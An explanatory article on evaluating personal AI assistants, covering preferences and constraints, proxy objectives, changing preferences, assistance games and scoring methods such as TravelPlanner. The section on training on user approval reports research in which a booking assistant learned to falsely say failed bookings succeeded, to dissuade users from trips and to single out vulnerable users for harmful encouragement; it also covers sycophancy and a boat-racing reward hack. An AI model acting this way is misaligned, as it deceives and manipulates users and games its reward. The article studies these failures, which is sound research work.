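# Evaluating personal AI assistants that adapt to user preferences under implicit and explicit constraints

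## What does a personal assistant have to get right?

A personal AI assistant answers questions or carries out tasks for one user, usually with access to that user's past conversations, data or apps. It may sort mail, keep a calendar, order groceries or book a table. Two people can send the same request and need different results, so researchers evaluating an assistant need facts about the user as well as the task.

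*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone, gives the example of a user who types "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The assistant needs to know the restaurant, the time and the number of people. Past bookings show the restaurant, but the time and the number of people are specific to tomorrow's dinner, so the assistant has to ask. If it books without asking, the reservation may be for the wrong time or the wrong number of people.

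Such a request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out details that its success for this user depends on. Nearly every request leaves something out, such as which browser the assistant should use, but a request is underspecified only if the missing details affect its success.

### Preferences and constraints

A preference is what a user would rather have, as a matter of degree. A constraint is a condition that, if violated, makes the result unacceptable to the user, however good it is otherwise. A diner who prefers a window table may take one by the kitchen without complaint, but a diner in a wheelchair cannot use a restaurant with a flight of steps at the door, even if the menu is better. A single attribute can involve both a preference and a constraint. For example, someone may prefer to spend about £30 a head on dinner and be unable to pay more than £50. A test should score preferences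 and constraints differently. Averaging over preferences makes sense because a gain on one can offset a loss on another, but including a broken constraint in the average can make a useless result look fairly good.

Preferences and constraints can each be explicit or implicit. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of personalised assistants, calls a preference explicit when the user specifies it directly and implicit when the system has to infer it from behaviour or context. The number of guests tomorrow fits neither description, because the user has not stated it and no behaviour reveals it. It is better to define "implicit" more broadly, as whatever the user has not put into words but expects the assistant to respect, and "explicit" as whatever the user has put into words, now or earlier. If the user mentioned an allergy in March and leaves it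 out of a request in October, it is still an explicit constraint, which the assistant has to look up rather than infer.

Xu and colleagues point out that users' explicit statements of preference are very informative but rare, which is why developers rely so heavily on inference. They also distinguish preferences about manner, such as tone or style of reasoning, from preferences about subject matter. A wish for short answers tends to hold across tasks, while a liking for particular foods or films depends much more on the occasion.

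### Where the assistant can find a requirement

The information a personal assistant needs comes from five sources: the words of the request, the user's history, the state of the device or surroundings, norms that most people share, and what only the user knows.

A personal assistant has to identify the constraints a user states in a request and those the user leaves unsaid. A user who asks for a train that arrives before nine has stated the limit. Unstated constraints can be inferred from the user history, the record of past conversations and actions that the assistant may consult. For someone who has bought oat milk every week for a year, "the usual shopping" includes oat milk. The assistant must interpret history more carefully than a plain statement, since habits change and some past purchases may have been for a guest.

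The right result sometimes depends on the current state of the device or the surroundings. A user who has just landed in Lisbon and asks for an alarm at seven wants seven by Lisbon time, which the phone's clock shows. Shared norms also cover a great deal that no user would think to mention, such as not calling a friend at three in the morning to confirm lunch. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) lists twelve design principles, one of which is that an agent should have default courtesies that "match social expectations for a benevolent assistant". An assistant can follow such norms without knowing anything about the people involved, though it will sometimes be wrong, for instance when the friend works nights.

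Some information can only come from the user. For example, no record shows how much the user wants to spend on a cousin's wedding present, and the user may not have decided until somebody asks.

A missing detail is inferable if the user's history settles it, and ask-only if only the user can supply it. In the restaurant request, the restaurant's name is inferable, and the time and party size are ask-only. The distinction is less clear in practice. If the user has booked for two on each of the last thirty Fridays, a table for two this Friday is a reasonable guess, but whether the assistant should act on it depends on how serious a mistake would be. The user can also supply an ask-only detail during the task, by answering a question or correcting a draft booking. Xu and colleagues distinguish data that exist before a task begins from data the user produces during it, such as corrections, ratings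 or response times.

Access to more information about a user does not always help. Over-personalisation means applying something known about the user where it is irrelevant, unwelcome or harmful. For example, an assistant with access to a user's medical letters might mention a diagnosis in a note to a restaurant.

### The parts of an evaluation

In the simplest kind of test, the text of the task determines the right answer. If the request is for a table for four at a named seafood restaurant at 7.30 tomorrow evening, anyone can check the booking against the request without knowing who sent it. Ning and colleagues observe that the usual tests of assistants that operate computers take this form and start each task with no knowledge of the user, which leaves the assistant nothing to infer or ask.

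To test a personal assistant, a designer writes a task, often an underspecified request together with working copies of the apps the assistant will use. The designer also decides what the assistant may know about the user, from a short profile to months of history. If the assistant is allowed to ask questions, someone has to play the user and answer them. People are slow and expensive, so many tests use a simulated user instead. This is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with preferences set by the designer.

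The test then needs a standard of success. This is commonly a rubric, a list of criteria written for one task, which a marker uses to judge the result. A rubric for the restaurant request might have four criteria: a reservation exists, and it is for the usual restaurant, the right time, and the right number of people. The marker can be a person, a program that inspects the booking app's records, or a model judge, a language model that marks another system's output.

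Two common ways of turning marks into a score can give very different results. Suppose an assistant handles ten such bookings and gets only the party size wrong each time. It meets 75% of the criteria on average, but its full task success, the share of tasks in which it meets every criterion, is zero. Full task success suits constraints, because a table for two is little use to a party of five, but it is harsh on preferences, since a table the user likes slightly less counts as a complete failure. Both scores measure a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the user wants, so an assistant can score well while the user is unhappy.

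The larger difference from an ordinary test is where the right answer comes from. Xu and colleagues describe personalisation as a process that lets the same task specification lead to different outcomes for different users, so the text of the request cannot serve as the answer key. The key consists of facts about one user, which the test's author has recorded or invented and the assistant has to discover. Without those facts, a marker cannot tell whether a booking should have been for two people or five. If the invented user is unlike real users, or the rubric omits something this user would mind, a high mark is weak evidence of how well the assistant would serve anyone.

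### From interface agents to ChatGPT

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two early assistants built at the MIT Media Laboratory, a "mail clerk" and a "calendar manager". Maes and Kozierok thought the existing alternatives took too much work, because either users had to write and maintain their own rules or engineers had to enter large amounts of knowledge that then stayed fixed. Their agents learned by watching the user instead. Each agent stored every situation with the action the user took, compared a new situation with the closest stored ones (five, for example), and predicted an action with a level of confidence. Above a "tell-me" threshold the agent suggested the action, and above a higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and could demand more confidence for actions that were hard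 to reverse. In a first test with simulated users, seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of meeting problems and came to make mostly correct predictions, with low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected real users to be less consistent, which would slow the learning. They also noted that the method works only if the user's behaviour repeats itself and differs from other people's. An agent can't learn to predict something with no repeating pattern, such as the number of guests tomorrow, and a built-in rule may do better where everyone behaves alike.

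Horvitz's LookOut system, from Microsoft Research, calculated whether to act or ask. It read the user's open email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It then did nothing, asked, or drafted an appointment, whichever had the highest expected value for the user. If the only options are acting and doing nothing, and the user gains b from a wanted action and loses c from an unwanted one, then at probability p the expected gain from acting is pb and the expected loss is (1 − p)c, so acting is worthwhile when p is above c/(b + c). If an unwanted appointment does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should act only when it is more than 80% sure. Asking usually does less harm than a wrong action and less good than a right one, so it tends to be the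 best choice at middling probabilities. Horvitz noted that the thresholds change with the circumstances. For example, interrupting someone who is deep in other work raises c, so the system should be surer before it acts.

LookOut dealt with one kind of task in one program. Assistants built on language models accept plain-language requests on almost any subject, and developers have since given them memory and access to other apps. A prominent example is ChatGPT, which had 1.2 billion weekly users according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI released its first memory feature in April 2024, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. That feature saved notes during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip, and the notes went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a process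 it calls "dreaming", which reviews past chats in the background and curates memories from them. A newer version, which OpenAI began to release in June 2026, writes a summary that the user can read and correct. It also revises memories as time passes, so that ChatGPT does not refer to last month's holiday as upcoming.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, by late 2026 ChatGPT's memory could draw on past chats, saved memories, standing instructions from the user, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, although the sources vary by plan and region. The memory does not keep every detail. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food, which ChatGPT may take into account when the user later asks what to have for lunch. The company advises users to put anything ChatGPT must always consider into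 saved memories. That advice matters most for constraints such as a peanut allergy, since forgetting one could put the user in hospital, whereas forgetting a taste for Thai food would only mean one fewer idea for lunch. Users also cannot fully check what ChatGPT has drawn on. OpenAI warns that the memory summary may omit details and that the sources shown under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it.

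ChatGPT can also act on what it finds. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across connected apps and files. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, from 25 August it could complete tasks on some websites that require a login, and a new Gmail message could trigger a task. In October OpenAI let iCloud users connect their mail and calendar, which allowed ChatGPT to update calendar events. OpenAI also launched "dots", proactive assistants that take on continuing responsibilities, in late September and extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can link to more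 than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI claims reported by the trade news site PYMNTS in *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026).

Before ChatGPT runs a supported action, it may show a card that describes the action. OpenAI says the user can refuse, allow the action once, allow it along with later low-risk actions, or always allow it. This resembles the "do-it" threshold that Maes and Kozierok described in 1993, except that they tied permission to the agent's confidence in its prediction, while OpenAI's low-risk option ties it to the risk of the action. Permission to act does not ensure that the action suits the user. A card that proposes a table for two at half past seven lets the user correct the time and the number of people, if the user reads it. A user who has chosen "always allow" may not get that chance, in which case the assistant has to get the details right before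 it books.

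## Why can the user's objective not simply be written down and maximised?

A user who asks for a restaurant booking wants the best result among those that meet certain conditions. Let X be the set of results the assistant could bring about, and let U(x) be the user's utility, a number that is higher the better result x is for this user. The user has stated some constraints, and a result meets the i-th of them when gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. With a limit of £40 a head, g(x) is the price minus 40. The user also has constraints they have not stated, and a result meets the j-th of those when hⱼ(x) ≤ 0. The user's problem is then:

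maximise U(x) over all x in X, subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i and hⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j.

The assistant cannot solve this problem, because it knows only the gᵢ. It has to replace U with a proxy objective Û, such as a restaurant's average rating online, and solve an easier one:

maximise Û(x) over all x in X, subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i.

Asking the user to write down U and the hⱼ as well is not a reliable solution. Users cannot always list every condition, and they sometimes form their preferences only after seeing the options. Those preferences can change while the assistant works, and users do not always choose what they would endorse on reflection.

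### Three restaurants

Suppose a user asks for the best-rated place for dinner on Saturday at no more than £40 a head. The user has a shellfish allergy, which they have never mentioned to the assistant. Their babysitter leaves at ten, so they cannot travel for more than 30 minutes. Three restaurants have a free table.

| Restaurant | Rating | Price a head | Journey | Safe with a shellfish allergy |
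|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Kitchen | 4.8 | £38 | 10 minutes | No |
| Mill House | 4.6 | £35 | 55 minutes | Yes |
| Corner Bistro | 4.2 | £30 | 15 minutes | Yes |

All three are within the price limit, so an assistant that maximises the rating books Harbour Kitchen. If the user rejects it because of the allergy, the assistant moves on to Mill House, which is too far away. Corner Bistro is the only restaurant the user can accept, and it has the lowest rating. A test that scored bookings only on rating and price would rank an assistant that books Harbour Kitchen above one that books Corner Bistro. A more thorough search wouldn't help, since it might only find a seafood restaurant with a rating of 4.9.

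An assistant can do better without knowing the hidden constraints if it can estimate p(x), the probability that result x meets them. It can then choose the result with the highest p(x)V(x) − (1 − p(x))c, where V(x) is the benefit of an acceptable result and c is the harm from an unacceptable one. This extends Horvitz's calculation from whether to act to which action to take. In the restaurant example, let V be the rating and c be 20. If the assistant estimates a 0.8 chance that Harbour Kitchen, a seafood restaurant, suits an unknown diner, booking it scores 3.84 − 4 = −0.16. Corner Bistro, with an estimated chance of 0.97, scores about 3.5. The calculation depends on good estimates of p and c, which differ from user to user.

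### How unstated conditions add up

Most requests come with more than two unstated conditions. Suppose a result that meets the stated request has a 90% chance of meeting each unstated condition, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all k conditions is 0.9^k, or 59% for five conditions and 35% for ten. To have a 90% chance of meeting all ten, the assistant would need about a 99% chance on each. If it finds out five of the ten and satisfies them, its chance of meeting all ten rises from 35% to 59%.

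Real conditions are rarely independent. A restaurant with a ramp at the door probably has room for a pushchair too. If each of ten conditions rules out a tenth of the restaurants, the chance that a restaurant meets all ten can be anywhere from 0.9, when the same restaurants fail every condition, to zero, when each condition rules out a different tenth.

Correlation between the rating and the user's unstated conditions can matter even more, because the assistant favours highly rated restaurants. Suppose 100 restaurants are within the price limit and 90 of them meet an unstated condition, such as being quiet enough for a grandparent with a hearing aid. Popular restaurants tend to be loud, so six of the ten that fail might be among the ten highest rated. A restaurant picked at random from those ten then has a 0.4 probability of meeting the condition. With five independent conditions like this,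 the probability of meeting them all is 0.01, compared with 0.59 for a restaurant picked at random from all 100.

The correlation can also help the user. Diners mark a restaurant down for a dirty kitchen, so a high rating is some evidence of a clean one. If highly rated places meet each of ten conditions independently with probability 0.98, the chance of meeting them all is 0.82. To estimate how often a maximising assistant will fail, a test designer therefore has to check the results the assistant picks from a list long enough to give it a real choice, rather than typical results.

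### Why users leave conditions out

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent should do, and the reward for doing it, in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review why people normally can't write one. People fail to foresee some situations, and thinking through the rest and drafting terms for them takes effort that may not be worth it. Some conditions are hard to describe unambiguously or impossible for a court to verify. The paper gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties do not intend this seemingly complete contract to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

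Someone typing a request on a phone has even less reason to be thorough. They may not think of the babysitter until they see a restaurant 55 minutes away, and "lively but not too lively" would be hard to define anyway. Leaving details open can also be sensible. Parties to a contract sometimes postpone terms because they expect to know more later, and a user who asks for "somewhere nice" may plan to react to the first suggestion. A test that allows one answer and no correction removes the chance to refine a request, which users rely on.

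Designers of AI systems have the same difficulty when they write a reward function, the formula that assigns a value to each thing a system might do. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and shared culture supply implied terms, so someone buying peas doesn't have to specify that they should be edible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. In a personal assistant, this ability would cover what nearly everyone expects, but it would not reveal one user's 30-minute travel limit.

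### When the proxy omits something the user values

A written objective can omit a strict constraint, such as an allergy that rules out particular restaurants, or something that matters by degree, such as comfort or free time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, maximising a proxy that captures most but not all of what the user values eventually does harm.

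In their model, L attributes describe the state of the world, and the human's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. Limited resources restrict the world to states s where C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once the limit is reached, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The human gives the AI system a proxy that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

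If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the system could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

That outcome is harmless if the omitted attributes can't fall very far. The main theorem gives two conditions for a serious loss. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, together with rising costs, can produce this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Then, whatever level of utility one names, maximising the proxy ends below it, regardless of which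 attributes the proxy includes or how it is optimised.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender system. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total utility of 18. Optimising the proxy can help at first. If all four attributes reach 5, total utility is 20, the maximum. But the proxy has only risen from 6 to 10 and can still increase. If attributes cannot fall below zero, the process ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The proxy has then risen to 14.1, while total utility has fallen to 14.1, about 4 lower than at the start. Total utility could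 fall much further only if attributes could go far below zero.

The theorem applies best to an assistant with a lot of freedom over the user's money or time. An assistant told to find the best hotel within a holiday budget can always save more for the hotel by choosing worse flights, until the user has to change planes twice in the middle of the night. The theorem applies less well to a choice among three restaurants, because the assistant can't keep trading one thing for another. An allergy also breaks the assumption of continuous utility, because one ingredient can turn a good dinner into a medical emergency. Some omissions from the objective are therefore worse than the theorem implies, because they can cause serious harm without prolonged optimisation.

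One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine is to keep every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it was. If the proxy values the included attributes as the human does, any gain on the proxy is then a gain for the human. For example, an assistant moving Thursday's meetings could leave the rest of the week unchanged. But someone has to know what to leave unchanged, and that list is as long as the list of unstated conditions.

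The human can instead keep revising the proxy. This works if the system is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only where the proxy benefits. In the worst case, a system that isn't efficient might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the human could react. With an efficient system, the human builds the proxy from the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. Small improvements in that proxy then improve the human's life, as long as the human updates it before the system has changed too much. Revising the proxy often while also protecting the omitted attributes can bring the human to the best possible state. Both remedies assume that the human can see the whole situation and knows what matters most in it. An evaluation can check related properties, such as whether the assistant changed anything outside the task and whether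 the user had a chance to correct it in time.

### Preferences that form or change along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model treats U as fixed, so the only difficulty is conveying it to the machine. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this assumption. Citing the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic among others, they argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person judges the options by separate values, such as cost and comfort, weighs those judgements against one another as far as possible, and then decides. Someone with a week off may have no preference between a cottage by the sea and a few days in Vienna until they see what each would involve.

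Sometimes a person weighs two options and still has no answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "preferential gap", where the person prefers neither option but does not find them equally good either. If the person were exactly indifferent between the cottage and Vienna, a £5 discount on one would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. A single utility function cannot represent a gap because it gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two are equal. A test designer who fixes the user's preferences in advance may therefore set an expected answer that the real person would not yet have reached, and may mark down an assistant that sets out both options and leaves the choice to the user.

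Preferences also change after they have formed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Both instructions are explicit, so better records of what she said would not show which one to follow. The assistant may also have contributed to the change. If it was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

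To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions, in which a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. In their version, the score also depends on θ, the user's current state of mind, which the assistant's actions can change. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him but turns him into a believer, so each later exposure is worth +100 by his new standards. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets its highest total by converting him.

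Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, by the user's preferences at that moment | Favours making the user easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Satisfaction with the whole period, by the user's last preferences | Ignores any objection the user had earlier |
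| Initial reward | Satisfaction by the user's first preferences | Can lock those preferences in, or make the later user miserable |
| Natural shifts | Satisfaction by the preferences the user would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping the user's preferences improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how preferences develop | May leave the assistant little it can do |
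| Myopic reward | Satisfaction with the next step only | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Satisfaction by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| ParetoUD | Results that every possible version of the user rates at least as highly as having no assistant | Sometimes only doing nothing qualifies |

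Anyone who evaluates an assistant over weeks or months has to make a similar choice. Scoring it against a fixed user profile written before the test means judging everything by the user's initial preferences. Thumbs-up ratings during use measure real-time reward, and a satisfaction survey at the end measures final reward. For the same conversations with Alice, the assistant could score low against the profile and high on the survey. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the optimum will resolve this. But they note that people help one another acceptably without one, and think AI assistants might too.

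### What people choose and what they endorse

Developers who infer preferences from behaviour need a model of how the two are linked. In a common one, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If two meals have utilities of 2 and 1, a person with β = 1 chooses the better meal about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95%. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either.

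This model treats mistakes as random noise, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from their own interests in systematic ways. For example, a user may order a takeaway at eleven most nights and wish they cooked more. Because the pattern is regular, the model infers a strong liking for takeaways, and an assistant that learns from the order history will suggest another one. More data of the same kind won't correct the error, because behaviour alone cannot show which choices reflect a person's values and which are mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that account for people's limited time and attention and give more weight to choices made after longer thought.

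Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function, which gives each outcome a single score, can be adequate for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality. For an assistant that helps one person with everything over a long period, they propose aiming instead for the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, respects the values behind a request, leaves hard choices to the user and does not manipulate them. An evaluator could check some of this directly, for instance whether the assistant presented both sides of a close decision. But people disagree about how far a good assistant should go in reminding someone of a resolution they are about to break, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to settle such questions.

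### Assistance games

One response to these problems is to build an assistant that treats the objective as uncertain. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. A parameter θ determines how much reward each outcome brings. Both players are told the initial probability of each value of θ, but only the human is told the actual value. Both receive the human's reward, so both gain when the human teaches the robot about θ.

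For example, suppose a human wants some mixture of paperclips and staples, where each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If the human makes two staples and the robot infers that θ is below a third, its average estimate of θ is one sixth. Ninety staples would then be worth 75 on average and the even mixture 50, so the robot makes staples.

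If θ is 0.49, staples are slightly better. A human thinking only about the first round would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would follow with 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the first round is worth only 1, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. An action that looks like a small mistake on its own can therefore be good teaching, and an assistant that treats every action as the user's best attempt at the task will misread it.

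The natural measure of success in such a game is regret, the reward the robot would have collected if it had known θ minus the reward it did collect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured regret in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters. Regret was lower when demonstrations were designed to teach the robot than when they simply performed the task well. The accuracy of the robot's reward estimate was only weakly related to regret. Testing what an assistant knows about a user's preferences is therefore a poor substitute for checking its results. An assistant can misjudge a preference that never affects a booking, or know the user almost perfectly and miss the one fact that matters for a particular booking.

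*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the idea to repeated interactions between a human and an assistant, where the human's private information can vary from round to round. It compares the pair's result with a fixed fraction of what the best joint strategy would have achieved in hindsight. Poor teaching by the user lowers this score just as poor learning by the assistant does. Recorded conversations can't show how well the pair would perform together, because the recorded user was responding to a different assistant.

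The framework has drawn several objections, some from its inventors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their best solution assumes the human and the robot can coordinate perfectly in advance, which is infeasible with real people. It is also still standard to assume that both know how likely each θ is, as the definition in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) does, though no user knows what an assistant expects of people in general. The original game gives the human a fixed θ that they know from the start, which conflicts with the evidence that preferences form late and change. Finally, if the possible values of θ leave out allergies, the robot will not ask about shellfish, however uncertain it is among those values.

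Computation was another obstacle. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that reduced the computation exponentially and no longer required a fully rational human. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier studies still used small grid worlds with around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, whereas its own environment has about 10^400. That removes much of the objection about scale, but an evaluator still cannot calculate regret for a real person, because the calculation requires the true θ, which only the designer of a simulated user has.

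### Training on user approval

Developers often use approval as a proxy for what users want, since people give it freely and it seems to come directly from them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effect of training a model to maximise it. Simulated users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

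In one of their four settings, a booking assistant's booking tool always failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had described the same incentive in theory. A system that values reward across different instructions gains by steering the user towards instructions that are easier to satisfy.

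In a therapy setting, Williams and colleagues varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while it behaved properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly show this, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples to training improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a model judge to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation.

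These experiments show that approval can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does so in real products. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems. They describe one of the four, in which users enjoy taking harmful advice, as unrealistic. The booking result is harder to dismiss, because any user who can't see a failed tool call might reward a false confirmation.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because it was too flattering. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for optimising language models for users' well-being, cites OpenAI's rollbacks of flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not a rare edge case. It argues that people reward affirmation in the short term, so models learn to endorse users' views when they should only offer support. The rollbacks alone do not show which part of the training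 caused the flattery.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they favour, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or with good judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the model could already give. Suppose 10% of a model's possible answers are sycophantic, but 40% of its top-scoring answers are. Training towards the top then makes the model more sycophantic. As with the loud restaurants, the damage depends on how the hidden fault correlates with the score.

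Studies disagree about how much of the effect comes from this stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to measurement. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. If an objection lowers confidence by 20 percentage points, a model that began 60% sure of its answer may change it, while one that began 90% sure will not. According to the paper, training after the initial stage has a far greater effect on how firmly a model holds its answers than on how far a user's claim moves it. A change in the score may therefore be weak evidence of a change in deference.

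Sycophancy tests also differ in what they measure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies several of them across the stages of training. One measures whether a model changes its answer under pushback, and another whether it sides with the political or personal beliefs a user has just described. A third measures whether it protects the user's self-image, for instance by accepting a doubtful premise or by telling someone they were in the right when most readers of their story thought otherwise. An assistant could do well on all three and still tell a user that a failed booking had gone through, which an evaluator would catch only by checking the restaurant's records.

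## Can the assistant meet every requirement the user did state, and still find the best option?

When a user puts every condition into the request, the assistant has nothing to guess, and a program can often check the result. If the user wants three days in Chicago for under $900 without flying, the program can add up the prices and check that the plan includes no flights. This tests only the stated constraints gᵢ, but it is a sensible place to start, because an assistant that breaks limits it has read will probably also break limits it has to infer.

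### Checking a plan by program

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. For each request, an assistant searches a fixed database of nearly four million records on flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay, then returns a day-by-day plan. The easiest requests come from one person with a budget. Harder ones can involve groups of up to eight and add conditions such as a type of cuisine, a private room or no flights. Twenty graduate students wrote plans that met every condition, so a perfect score is possible. The researchers then reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan, because the original budgets might have allowed too many plans.

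The program checks each plan against the stated conditions, which Xie and colleagues call hard constraints, and against eight rules of common sense. For example, the plan must use only places in the database, include somewhere to sleep, and keep each day's activities in that day's city. Most of the eight are implicit constraints that nearly every traveller shares. The rule against eating at the same restaurant twice is more doubtful, since a traveller may want to return to one they liked. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that the rules reflect the research team's own consensus.

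A program takes little compute to rerun and always gives the same verdict, whereas a model judge's verdict may vary. But in TravelPlanner, the assistants wrote their plans as ordinary text, and the language model GPT-4-Turbo had to turn each plan into structured data before the program could read it. A mistake at that step could make a good plan fail. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer travel test, avoids this problem by having assistants return their plans in a structured format.

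In the first TravelPlanner results, GPT-4-Turbo passed only 0.6% of the 1,000 test tasks, and four other models passed none. Incomplete searching was part of the problem. For seven-day trips, GPT-4-Turbo noted the results of 0.8 flight searches on average, while the reference plans needed four. Even when given all the necessary information, it passed only 4.4%.

### Average marks and full task success

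With the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense rules and 44.3% of the stated constraints on average. Both figures are far higher than the 4.4% of plans that met every requirement, because they count partial successes. A traveller can't use a plan that books no hotel for the last night, even if it gets four other things right.

Small chances of failure add up across stated requirements, as they do across unstated conditions. If an assistant meets each of eight criteria 90% of the time and failures are independent, it meets all eight in 43% of tasks. Depending on how the failures overlap, an assistant with the same 90% average could meet all eight in anywhere from 20% to 90% of tasks. Researchers can't calculate one figure from the other, so they should report both.

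Full task success measures how often a user could accept the result as it stands, while the average shows how close the failures were. Either can mislead on its own. Xie and colleagues also tried a simple program that looks for the cheapest options. It met 72.0% of the commonsense rules. It also met 52.4% of the stated constraints, more than GPT-4-Turbo met with the information supplied, but none of its plans was acceptable. Developers also need the pass rate for each criterion, because an average gives an overspent budget the same weight as a repeated restaurant.

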